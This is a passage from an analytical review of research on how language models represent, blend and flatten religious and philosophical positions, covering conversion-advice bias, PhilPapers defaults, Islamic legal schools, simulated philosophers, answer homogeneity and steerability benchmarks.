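The reported findings on grief are also inconsistent. According to the paper's summary, models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical troubles such as grief. But in the results for the 150 questions, grief is among the categories with the most mentions, and Axios reports that the highest rate for any topic was 16%. The summary may describe the larger set of questions, which seems to use different categories. The grief category has only ten questions, so one question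 on which every model mentioned religion would account for ten of the 16 percentage points.

Even so, an average of 8.4% under such an easy standard suggests that models often leave religion out by default when answering these questions. Kadous and colleagues likewise found that models gave mostly secular advice to users who had not stated their faith. But a model can get full marks for mentioning a religion even if it describes it inaccurately, for example by telling a grieving Muslim that Islam forbids weeping for the dead, although well-known hadiths describe Muhammad weeping for his infant son. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether religion appears in answers, not the quality of what models say about it.

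### Advice about changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), another CEFE-AI study, used questions that name two traditions but leave the model to decide how to treat them. A simulated user said they had belonged to one group all their life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The study covered 14 religious categories, including atheists and agnostics, which make 182 possible conversions, counting each direction separately. Twenty models answered each one, and GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

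Each category's "directional preference" is its average score for joining minus its average score for leaving. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest preferences on average, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. For all 20 models, joining Catholicism scored higher than leaving it, and leaving Jehovah's Witnesses scored higher than joining.

Grok 4.20 showed the largest asymmetries. When a Catholic felt drawn to Buddhism, it recommended deeper Catholic practice and warned against "spiritual tourism", and the answer scored 2. When a Buddhist felt drawn to Catholicism, it suggested that the attraction might be what Christians call grace, and the answer scored 7.

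Averages across models hide some of these differences. Buddhism looks close to neutral overall, but Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 strongly disfavoured it while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it. The advice a Buddhist user gets would therefore depend on which model they use.

The preferences are also relative. Every conversion counts once as joining and once as leaving, so the preferences across the 14 categories must add up to zero. Suppose a model gave every conversion a neutral 4, but scored joining the Jehovah's Witnesses 2 and leaving them 6. The Witnesses would have a preference of −4, and each of the other 13 groups about +0.3. All 13 would appear slightly favoured, although the model treated them identically. This effect can't explain Grok's treatment of Buddhists and Catholics, but it is a reason not to read much into a small positive preference.

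Six people from the research group scored 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's scores closely matched theirs. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers GPT-5.4 scored as about 0.8 points more encouraging than the people did. The paper's explanation reverses this difference, describing the people as the ones who found those answers more encouraging.

Israelsen and colleagues don't treat every asymmetry as bias, since religions differ in how readily they accept converts and how much they demand of them. GPT-5.4's answer to a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses included a warning about shunning. Witnesses do shun many former members, so an accurate answer would probably sound discouraging. DeepSeek v3.1's answer to an agnostic included "we believe in continuing revelation", as if a Latter-day Saint had written it, and scored 7. Latter-day Saints do hold this belief, so the doctrine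 was correct even though the answer was in effect recruitment.

The scores don't reflect doctrinal mistakes either. Grok's answer to the Catholic included the claim that in most forms of Buddhism salvation comes by one's own effort alone. This leaves out much of Buddhist devotion, including Pure Land Buddhism, one of the largest branches in East Asia, whose followers rely on the Buddha Amitabha to bring them to rebirth in his paradise. Grok's score of 2 reflects its tone, and an accurate but equally discouraging answer would have received much the same score.

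### Models' own philosophical answers

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers for their positions on many of the field's main disputes, so models' default answers can be compared with those of experts. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the survey to a range of frontier models. *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the university's summary of his results, reports that the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different.

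Models could share a default because each gives the most popular view among philosophers. If philosophers split 40%, 35% and 25% among three views, the models would all give the first, and the views of the other 60% would be missing. Freeborn's results don't always fit this explanation. The models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, a topic on which he says they clearly disagreed with philosophers. Their answers also tended to match those of Bayesian rationalists, who treat beliefs as probabilities to update on evidence, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. This looks more like the outlook of one intellectual community than a cross-section of philosophy. The university's summary gives no figures, so the strength of the pattern is unclear.

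The answers may also depend on how someone asks. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test from January 2025, asked five older models how they would answer "if you had opinions". One chose to divert the runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, and gave the consequentialist reason that this minimises harm. Under that instruction, a model that would normally set out both sides has to invent an opinion. Freeborn himself cautions against calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role the prompt suggests and may change their position when a user argues with them.

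Models that agree on a questionnaire can still act differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady gave models 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Three models judged whether each response was closer to consequentialism, which is based on outcomes, or deontology, which is based on duties. Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything users asked for. The labels are imprecise, since a consequentialist could also refuse to lie because dishonest assistants do more harm in the long run. But the contrast between Claude and Grok suggests that agreement about philosophical theories does not reliably predict behaviour.

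A model's answers when no tradition is named don't show how accurately it represents a philosophical school. A human consequentialist can teach Kant well, and a model that prefers consequentialism might too. Researchers could test this by asking the same models what Kant held and checking whether their mistakes lean toward their default views. Models may still express a narrow range of views when assigned a position, since *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* found that models simulating individual philosophers also varied less than the philosophers themselves.

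### How many views an answer covers

A default answer can present several views instead of choosing one. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the public's views a single answer represents. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions about politics, religion, family and personal values. Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements.

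The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints that an answer covers, averaged over the questions:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represented only the people who wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and those who wanted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights (5%). Its coverage would be 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. If the score were weighted by the share of participants who held each viewpoint, it would be 0.66.

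Scores adjusted for question difficulty ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to about 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, though the paper's abstract gives the top of the range as 0.41. An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would score 0.169, so the models usually represented more than one. Combining all eight models' answers would bring coverage to only 0.687.

The models didn't simply side with the majority either. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3, at 0.530, beat it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members disagree about whether an answer represents them. About 60 people took each question and divided into seven or eight groups on average, so a viewpoint held by 5% of participants might depend on three people's ratings.

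An answer can also seem neutral without representing many people. On 15 political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage of any model, but people in an earlier study of perceived political slant had rated it the second most slanted. Across the seven models in both studies, those with wider coverage tended to be seen as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41, where a more negative slant score means a stronger lean toward the Democrats). With only seven models, this could easily be chance.

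The eight models are now old, and repeating the survey for every new one would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time and kept the other seven models' ratings, which raises the correlation. The ranking based on the eight predicted scores has a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh of eight in the human ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. The automated version is therefore weak evidence about which newer models cover the most views.

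OvertonScore also depends on whether people feel represented, not on whether an answer describes their tradition correctly. A Catholic who sees no harm in consulting a medium might give a 5 to an answer that says the Church permits it. The score also doesn't directly penalize an answer for including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support. Suppose a model told the widow that some schools accept her marriage, that others reject it, and that a third group accepts it if she is over forty. The four schools give only the first two answers, so the model's coverage would be a perfect 1 but its validity would be two-thirds.

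## How distinct positions get blended or flattened

A model can lose the differences between positions in two ways. It can merge several traditions, so that a Catholic gets a partly Baptist answer. It can also flatten a single tradition, so that Hanafis appear to agree on something they dispute. Researchers can detect merging by comparing an answer with each tradition's texts. To detect flattening, they also need to know how much the tradition's members disagree.

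### How a blend can be nobody's view

For example, the Sunni schools of law have different rules on marriage. Hanafis don't require a guardian, Malikis don't require witnesses at the contract itself, and Shafi'is require both.

| School | The bride needs a guardian (P) | The contract needs witnesses (Q) | The marriage needs both (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | No | Yes | No |
| Maliki | Yes | No | No |
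| Shafi'i | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each school is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. Two of the three schools accept P and two accept Q, yet two reject "P and Q". (The Hanbalis generally agree with the Shafi'is here, so including them would turn the last column into a tie.) This contradiction is an example of the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in a 2002 paper.

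List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group answers if it must meet three conditions: it accepts any consistent set of views from each participant, gives every participant equal weight, and settles every proposition by the same rule, based only on the participants' views on that proposition.

One way to combine the schools is to take the majority answers on P and Q and deduce the answer on "P and Q". The marriage then needs both, which is the Shafi'i position and one the other two schools reject. Another way is to start from the majority answer on "P and Q", which implies that a couple can do without one of the requirements. That answer doesn't determine which one, and the Hanafis and Malikis disagree about it.

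A blend of several schools' positions can be consistent even if no school holds it. Suppose that on three unrelated questions, school A answers yes, yes, no; school B answers yes, no, yes; and school C answers no, yes, yes. The majority answer to each question is yes, but no school answers yes to all three.

These examples show what can happen when someone combines positions question by question, but they don't show that language models tally opinions. A model could still assemble a position from separate majorities by repeating several sentences that people write, such as "most scholars require a guardian".

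### Evidence of merging

Jonathan Karr, a researcher at the University of Notre Dame, has argued in several talks that models damage Catholic teaching in this way. Catholic Library's *Equivocation and Erosion*, the abstract of a talk he gave with Matthew Lad, argues that models trained on vast datasets can equivocate or blend perspectives, which can dilute the tenets that distinguish Catholicism. Karr and Lad accept that the same tendency is useful to people who want a broad overview, and they present Catholicism as a case study of a problem that may affect other faiths. A joint presentation by Karr and Conwill, also titled *Equivocation and Erosion*, examines how AI can blur doctrinal distinctions.

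The abstract presents an argument that merging happens but does not measure how often, and it names no models and gives no examples. Equivocation, or using one word in two senses, could cause merging, as with the word "justification." In classical Protestant theology, God justifies sinners by declaring them righteous. In Catholic teaching, justification also makes them inwardly righteous. A model that writes "Christians are justified by grace through faith" uses one word for both doctrines.

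That sentence would be a reasonable answer to a question about what the churches share, since Catholics and Lutherans agreed on similar wording in a joint declaration in 1999. But as an answer to "What does the Catholic Church teach about justification?" it leaves out the part that many Protestants still dispute.

The study of omitted religion by Wingate and colleagues can't show whether models blend traditions, because an answer that never mentions Catholicism can't confuse it with another faith. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models often simplify complex interpretive traditions, but doesn't measure how often.

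Researchers could use FiqhQA to measure blending, because it records all four schools' answers to every question. They could classify a wrong answer about Maliki law as a combination of parts of two schools' answers, another school's ruling, or an invention. The existing scores can't separate these errors, and would probably count a blend of Maliki and Shafi'i law as partly correct.

### Why the majority view can misdescribe a school

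Uniform answers aren't always a fault. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that developers tune models to be more accurate and less toxic, which naturally narrows the range of likely answers. If a school has only one ruling on a question, every model should give it, but uniform answers are misleading when the school is divided.

Suppose 60% of a school's jurists permit a practice and 40% forbid it. Researchers ask a model 100 times to answer as a jurist of that school, and it permits the practice every time. Each answer is a view that real jurists hold, but together the answers suggest that the school is unanimous.

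A simple accuracy test would reward this. If the researchers compare each answer with a jurist chosen at random, the model is right 60% of the time. A second model that permits the practice in 60% of its answers and forbids it in 40% describes the school much better, but it would match a random jurist less often:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If a model always gives the majority view, the overall position it presents becomes less typical as the number of questions grows. Suppose jurists split 60/40 on each of ten disputes, and a jurist's view on one has no connection with his view on another. The model would then present as typical a set of views that 0.6% of jurists hold (0.6 to the tenth power), or about one in 165.

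A single reply can tell an ordinary user that most of the school permits the practice and a large minority forbids it, so there is no need to simulate 100 jurists. The reply misrepresents the school if it gives the majority view as the only one.

### Simulated philosophers

Philosophers are useful for testing this because surveys record how much they disagree. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Yuanming Shi and Andreas Haupt (2026) used the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers who had answered at least some of the 100 questions in the PhilPapers survey. They gave models each philosopher's specialisms, interests and education, but not their views, and asked the models to answer the survey as that person. They tested seven models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that they had tuned.

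Shi and Haupt coded the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and calculated the variance for each question. The average was 0.062 for the real philosophers, 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most varied model, and 0.026 for GPT-5.1, the least varied. On ten questions, all of Claude's simulated philosophers gave the same answer.

Some of this loss comes from the method. The profiles contain little information about what a philosopher believes, and Shi and Haupt set the models' temperature to zero, so each simulated philosopher got the model's most likely answer. Such answers vary less than those of real philosophers. If the profiles explained a tenth of the differences among philosophers, correctly predicting the average answer for each type of profile would produce a variance of only about 0.006. The low variance makes these answers a poor substitute for a survey, but it doesn't prove that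 the models misunderstand philosophers.

The models also overstated how closely philosophers' specialisms predict their views, which is harder to excuse. GPT-5.1 linked specialising in the philosophy of biology to the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism, with a correlation of 0.93. Shi and Haupt checked this against the full PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers and found no significant link. In the same survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the average gap across the models was 69 points.

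Other associations are real. In the full survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, 61 percentage points more than other philosophers. In GPT-5.1's answers, the correlation between this specialism and theism was 0.88, which Shi and Haupt say accurately reflects the human pattern. But if endorsement is yes or no, a 61-point gap can't produce a correlation above about 0.61, however many specialists there are. The model seems to have exaggerated this link as well, although its answers also allowed for degrees of agreement.

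The 277 philosophers' own answers are a weaker check, because the philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered. This leaves an average of about 53 answers per question, and fewer than five specialists for each of the doubtful associations. People may also skip questions on which they have no firm opinion, and this would make the profession look more divided than it is.

The missing answers also complicate the study's finding that the models' answers to different questions are too closely correlated. The six largest patterns Shi and Haupt found across all the answers explained 22% of the variation among the real philosophers and 28% to 34% among the simulated ones. This suggests that the models reduce philosophical disagreement to fewer positions. However, the average association between a profile detail and a philosophical position was slightly weaker for the models (0.077 to 0.091)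 than for the people (0.099). With only 53 answers per question, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11, so the human figure is probably mostly noise. The exaggerated links to particular specialisms are better evidence of stereotyping than either average.

Shi and Haupt then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 3,434 pairs of answers to prefer a philosopher's real position over its opposite. Afterwards, the correlations between its answers were closer to the human pattern, and a standard measure of mismatch fell by 60%. But its average variance also fell, from 0.042 to 0.028, and its simulated philosophers were unanimous on 15 questions. One explanation that Shi and Haupt consider is that this kind of training teaches a model to settle on a single "correct" position, which in the 60/40 example would mean always permitting the practice.

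### Right averages, missing disagreement

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a much older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They used an earlier survey about scientific realism, the view that science reveals what the world is really like, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. In it, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). The model rated the same statements in the role of each participant. The prompts gave each physicist's field and experience, and each philosopher's declared position, such as structural realism.

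On average, the simulated ratings of a statement differed from the real ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Physicists were more inclined toward realism than philosophers in both sets of ratings, but the gap shrank from 4.3 points in the real ratings to 2.3 in the simulated ones.

Although the prompts included what each philosopher believed, the model's averages for philosophers were no more accurate than its averages for physicists. Its largest error for the philosophers, 21.4 points, was on a statement that physics can't tell us what the universe is made of but its mathematics captures the world's structure. This view is structural realism, one of the positions named in the prompts.

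The averages also hide how much people disagreed. The standard deviation of the real ratings was larger than that of the simulated ratings, by about 15 points for physicists and 12 for philosophers. People's ratings often clustered near one end of the scale or spread across all of it, while the simulated ratings clustered around a central value. If half of a group rated a statement 10 and the other half rated it 90, a model that gave everyone 50 would match the average exactly but miss each person's rating by 40 points.

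Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the simulated people held more coherent views. On a scale from 0 to 50, they scored 7.7 points higher than the real physicists and 5.0 points higher than the real philosophers. The scale measures how consistently someone's ratings favour one side. A convinced realist who gives 90 to every realist statement and 10 to every opposing one gets the maximum, and so does someone who gives 50 to everything. The simulated people may therefore have scored higher partly because they stayed closer to the middle.

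In both experiments, the members of a simulated group varied less than real people do. GPT-3.5 narrowed the gap between physicists and philosophers, while the newer models exaggerated the gaps between specialists and other philosophers. The labels may explain the difference between these results, because "philosophy of biology" shares a word with "the biological view", which invites a stereotype, whereas "physicist" doesn't name a philosophical position.

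### How alike models' answers are

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to give much the same answers to open questions, which they called an "Artificial Hivemind". They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how similar pairs of embeddings were. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Answers to the same prompt often scored above 0.8, while answers to different prompts typically scored about 0.1.

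In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison proves little, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

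Embeddings seem especially unsuitable for comparing schools of law. "The school prescribes the funeral prayer for an absent person" and "The school does not prescribe the funeral prayer for an absent person" would probably score as very similar, though they are opposite rulings. A test of whether a model merges schools has to compare what its answers claim.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues never measured how varied people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so many people might give the same answer. They tried to check this by collecting human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

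Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and put each prompt to each model up to eight times. For 20 of the categories, he compared the models with American students who had listed examples for researchers around 2004. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of the students' first answers. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of the students named an oak first.

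Longer answers show a similar pattern. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models with those by the 1,039 contributors to 195 debates in the *New York Times*. An essay's main argument counted as unique if no other essay by the same kind of author, human or model, made substantially the same argument in that debate. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

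One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, and two of the nine human contributors made a similar argument. The other seven contributors wrote about subjects such as advertising, cultural differences and religious purification.

The contrast between 65.3% and 3.4% is probably exaggerated. The newspaper invited the contributors, presumably to get different views, so they may have disagreed more than nine ordinary readers would. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's essays on a debate to one representative argument, which removed any variety within that model's answers.

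### Training text, tuning and prompts

The training text is a plausible cause. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, told U.S. Catholic that models have learned from the popes' encyclicals but also from Twitter, and that there is a lot more Twitter. A model could blend Catholic teaching with popular beliefs about it because those beliefs appear far more often in its training text.

Parikh tested a simpler version of this idea, that models choose whichever word is most common in writing. If they chose words in proportion to their frequency in writing, the favourite answer in each category would make up about 12% of answers on average. It made up 63%. Among the words the models gave, the favourite was the most common in writing in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, the models named carrots 92% of the time and almost never named potatoes, although "potato" is the more common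 word.

This doesn't rule out the training text as a cause. Parikh also examined open models before any tuning. From a shortlist of about six popular answers, they already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. People may write "oak" more often when they need a typical tree, even if other tree names are common elsewhere. In the same way, a model's idea of Catholicism may depend less on how often people mention a doctrine than on how often they present it as typically Catholic.

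Tuning then makes the favourite more dominant. Parikh measured how often the open model OLMo 3.1 32B gave the favourite answer after each stage:

| Stage of training | Share of favourite answers |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 23% |
| After example answers | 54% |
| After preference training | 58% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 57% |

The largest increase came before preference training began. In Tülu 3, another open model, the later stages reduced the share from 22% to 18%. These results count against the common view that preference tuning causes most of the flattening. However, a model without tuning only continues a text, so part of the first increase comes from learning to answer questions.

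Preference tuning could still matter more for longer answers. Kim and colleagues gave pairs of essays to six automated evaluators, including two reward models of the kind that stand in for human preferences during tuning. Each evaluator chose the essay with common arguments over the one with unique arguments in 59% to 75% of debates. If a reward model did the same with religious answers, tuning could train a model to leave out a minority opinion, but Kim and colleagues didn't train a model to test this. Common arguments may also be better on average, since an evaluator that scored the quality of the reasoning chose them more often too.

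The prompt affects how varied a model's arguments are. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments the human contributors had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments made by several people, but only 68% of those made by a single person. Between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments matched nothing the contributors had written.

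An original argument does harm in an account of what a school holds, though not in an opinion essay. If the same pattern held for Islamic law, a model asked for every Hanafi opinion on a question would include the famous ones, miss many of the rare ones, and add some that no Hanafi has held.

Asking models for something unusual can also lead them to give similar answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for any fruit, they named four different ones. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12, but 78% of their answers were durian or rambutan. Schaeffer and colleagues had some success telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

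The most plausible explanation is that the training text makes one answer the most likely, tuning makes models give it more consistently, and the prompt determines how much else they mention. But the evidence for this comes from trees, metaphors and opinion essays. Researchers could test the explanation on doctrine by asking the open OLMo models, after each stage of training, about disputes between Abu Hanifa and his students, and checking whether the minority opinions disappear from the answers.

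Developers could also train a model mainly on one tradition's texts, which should reduce merging but might increase flattening. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* summarises the political scientist François Mabille's argument that the training texts of a religious AI act as an "implicit canon". His example is the AI of the Diyanet, Turkey's state religious authority, which reproduces official Hanafi teaching. Such a model is less likely to give a Shafi'i ruling by mistake, but it may present the Turkish state's version of Hanafi law as the whole school's position, even though some Hanafis in India and Pakistan follow other muftis.

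## Asking a model to answer from a named school

A user who wants a Maliki ruling or a Kantian argument can ask for one by name. The request can change the answer a lot, as it did when Graham and Noble added "in Christianity" to their ethics questions. To measure this steerability, researchers record how a model answers without instructions, tell it which position to take, and ask again. They then repeat the test with the opposite position, because a model may shift easily toward one position and hardly at all toward the other.

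### How far a model moves

Miehling and colleagues, at IBM, ran their 2024 test on six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. It covers 32 traits and opinions, such as agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the ends justify the means. For each one, the researchers had statements that fit it and statements that contradict it. They put some of these in the prompt as principles and asked the model whether it would say the others. Their steerability index for each direction is

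index = (distance from the extreme before steering − distance after steering) ÷ distance between the two extremes

The extremes are two imaginary models, one that always agrees and one that always disagrees. The published index compares whole distributions of answers, but single percentages show how it works. Suppose a model agrees that the ends justify the means in 20% of its answers. With one supporting principle in the prompt, it agrees in 50%. It was 0.8 from the upper extreme and is now 0.5 away, so the index is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 1 = 0.3. With one opposing principle, it agrees in only 5%, and the index for that direction is (0.2 − 0.05) ÷ 1 = 0.15. A negative index would mean that the model had moved away from the intended extreme.

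This model covered three-eighths of the distance it could move toward the belief and three-quarters of the distance it could move away from it, which was only 0.2. It looks twice as steerable toward the belief because the index's formula divides by the whole range, although Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the room a model has to move.

The difference matters for one of their main findings, that models are easier to steer away from a trait than toward it. After one principle, Llama 3 8B had an average index of 0.22 toward the traits and 0.56 away from them. To move down by 0.56 on average, it must have started at 0.56 or higher, so it could rise by at most 0.44. It therefore rose at least half as far as it could, and the asymmetry is probably smaller than it appears from the two figures.

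A high index also doesn't show that a model has reached the right position. Suppose an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its effects on everyone's welfare, would accept 70% of the statements about ends and means and reject the other 30%, which describe people who trample on others for their own benefit. A model that goes from accepting 20% of the statements to accepting 70% gets an index of 0.5 and could match the utilitarian exactly. A model that goes from 20% to 100% gets 0.8, the highest index possible from that starting point, but wrongly accepts the 30% that the utilitarian would reject.

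In one of the study's sample conversations, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B the principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness" and asked whether it often starts arguments. It replied that it loves to "stir the pot". Someone who ignores other people's needs could just as easily avoid arguments, so the model seems to have filled in the rest of a stereotype. Miehling and colleagues note that they did not study caricature. A model asked to answer as a Kantian might similarly condemn every compromise, including ones that most Kantians defend.

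### Reddit communities as stand-ins

A test can avoid this problem by giving each question a right answer. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as r/atheism and r/Christianity, or r/keto and r/vegan. For each topic that both communities discussed, the researchers showed GPT-4o batches of 50 comments from each, with the communities' names hidden. GPT-4o then wrote multiple-choice questions and chose the answer that each community would give. This produced about 5,500 questions with four options each.

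The best of the 13 models tested got about 65% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The top models exceeded 70% on religion and diet, which were among the easier subjects. The models differed most on political subjects. On abortion, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28%.

The paper's abstract compares the 65% with 81% for human experts, but this comparison is shaky. The experts were four volunteers who knew Reddit well, and the description of their work gives no accuracy figure. It does report a chance-corrected kappa of 0.815 between their combined answers and GPT-4o's, which may be where the 81% comes from. If so, their uncorrected agreement with GPT-4o would have been higher, about 91% if guessing succeeded half the time. The volunteers also had an easier task, because they chose between two options and the researchers discarded topics unfamiliar to them. The real gap could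 be larger or smaller than 16 points.

The test is better suited to measuring how well a model represents the way a community's members tend to talk, and even a perfect score would be little evidence that it represents a tradition accurately. No text or authority settles what r/Christianity believes, so the standard is GPT-4o's reading of a few dozen comments. Catholics, Baptists and atheists all post there, and nobody can overrule a popular comment that contradicts every church's teaching. One test topic is the dispute between Catholics and Protestants, and no single "r/Christianity" answer can be right for both.

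### Reasoning under five ethical theories

Experts can judge whether an argument follows from the texts of a philosophical theory. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, includes 150 dilemmas in which a model must reason under one of five named theories. People with training in moral philosophy wrote the marking criteria. The table shows the average scores of 14 models for the reasoning they produced before answering and for their final answers.

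| Theory | An act is right if... | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | the agent could want everyone to act on the same principle | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | it has the best overall consequences for everyone | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | a virtuous person would do it | 58.0 | 73.5 |
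| Gauthierian contractarianism | it fits rules that self-interested bargainers would accept | 56.7 | 68.8 |

Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and negative weights mark faults:

score = 100 × weight of positive criteria met and faults avoided ÷ total weight, ignoring signs

Suppose a Kantian dilemma about a promise had three criteria. The answer should ask whether everyone could act on the same principle (+3) and consider whether someone is being used merely as a means (+2), and it should not justify breaking the promise by the good results alone (−3). An answer that does the first, forgets the second and avoids the third scores 100 × (3 + 3) ÷ 8 = 75. If it also committed the fault, it would score 37.5. (The formula printed in the paper would, read literally, reward faults, but the published scores fit the description in its text.)

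Gauthier's theory had the lowest score in both columns. Virtue ethics scored just above it for reasoning, second from the bottom, but came third for final answers, which are what users normally read. The reasoning scores are also less reliable because, for the closed models, the researchers mostly had summaries of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35 for reasoning and 73 for its answers.

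Models may do worse on Gauthier because his theory resembles Scanlon's. Both derive morality from what people would agree to, but Scanlon's people want to justify themselves to one another as equals, while Gauthier's bargainers care only about their own gains. A model that argued from fairness would have moved from Gauthier's theory toward Scanlon's. *MoReBench* doesn't report how often this happened. It suggests instead that models do better on Kant and Bentham because academic writing covers them more, or because of how developers train models.

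Some models handled Gauthier's theory well. GPT-5's final answers scored 78 on Gauthier and 81 on Kant, while Claude Opus 4.1's scored 56 and 73. Claude's answers were about a third shorter, which gave them fewer chances to meet the criteria, but this doesn't explain why Claude trailed GPT-5 by so much more on Gauthier than on Kant.

Each theory has its own 30 dilemmas and its own criteria, so the difference between theories might arise because Gauthier's dilemmas are harder. The paper's statistical analysis accounts for differences between models but not between dilemmas. If models had to resolve the same dilemmas under all five theories, researchers could compare the theories directly and see whether a model ever changed its verdict when the theory changed.

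The prompt also includes a paragraph defining the theory, so a model can do well without remembering much about it. Answers are then judged partly against that definition. The definition of "Benthamite" utilitarianism allows well-being to mean happiness, the satisfaction of preferences or the fulfilment of needs, but Bentham meant pleasure and the absence of pain. A model that counted satisfied preferences as well-being would follow its instructions but depart from Bentham.

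### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

A model can recite a theory by repeating one of the many summaries in its training text. To apply the theory to an unfamiliar case, it has to work out which facts the theory treats as important. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały therefore invented a world of sentient geometric shapes, which political philosophers were unlikely to have discussed. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its number of angles. The researchers asked seven models, most of which were leading open models in December 2024, how to make this world just according to John Rawls, and then according to Robert Nozick.

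The two philosophers disagree about such cases. Rawls allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off most and everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions. Nozick thinks any inequality can be just as long as people acquired and exchanged what they have without violating anyone's rights. Since only the philosopher's name changed between the two prompts, a model that gave much the same advice in both would have failed to reflect this disagreement.

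Asghari and Biały marked the answers much as they would mark students' essays. All seven models recalled Rawls's main ideas, and five applied them properly. Only four fully recalled Nozick's ideas, and four applied them properly, but the two groups differed. Gemma 2 27B recalled the theory poorly yet applied it correctly, while Llama 3.3 70B recalled it and then recommended non-discrimination, which isn't one of Nozick's concepts. Two of the smaller models attributed views to Nozick that belong to Rawls, his opponent. Qwen 2.5 7B credited Nozick with "justice as fairness", Rawls's name for his own theory, and Llama 3.1 8B credited him with the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

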